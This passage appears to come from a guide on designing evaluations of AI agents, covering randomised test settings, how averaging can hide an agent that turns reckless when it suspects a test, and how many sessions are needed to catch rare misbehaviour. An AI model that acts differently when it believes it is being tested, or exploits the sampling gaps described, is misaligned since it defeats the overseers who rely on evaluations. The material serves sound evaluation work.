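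Another way to save money is to set all five premises at random for every session. Half the sessions would use a shell and half would use typed tools, half would run in the deployed harness and half in the test harness, and so on. Every session would then count towards all five comparisons, so about 4,600 sessions could replace 13,800. But each comparison would average over the other settings. If a harness makes an agent reckless only when the agent also suspects a test, the average will understate the effect, and measuring that combination would take more sessions.

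A small test can also miss a behaviour entirely. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of sessions, the chance that 100 independent runs contain no example is

```
0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%
```

A 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once requires 149 runs. Finding unknown kinds of misbehaviour takes far more, because one odd transcript among thousands is easy to overlook. OpenAI assumed its search would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, 700,000 conversations were enough to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour occurring in more than about 0.003% of conversations, a rate that would be expected to produce about 20 examples.

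An evaluator who can run only a few hundred sessions shouldn't divide them among six groups. It would be better to choose the one difference from deployment that seems most worrying, such as the harness, and test its effect on a behaviour that happens often enough to count.
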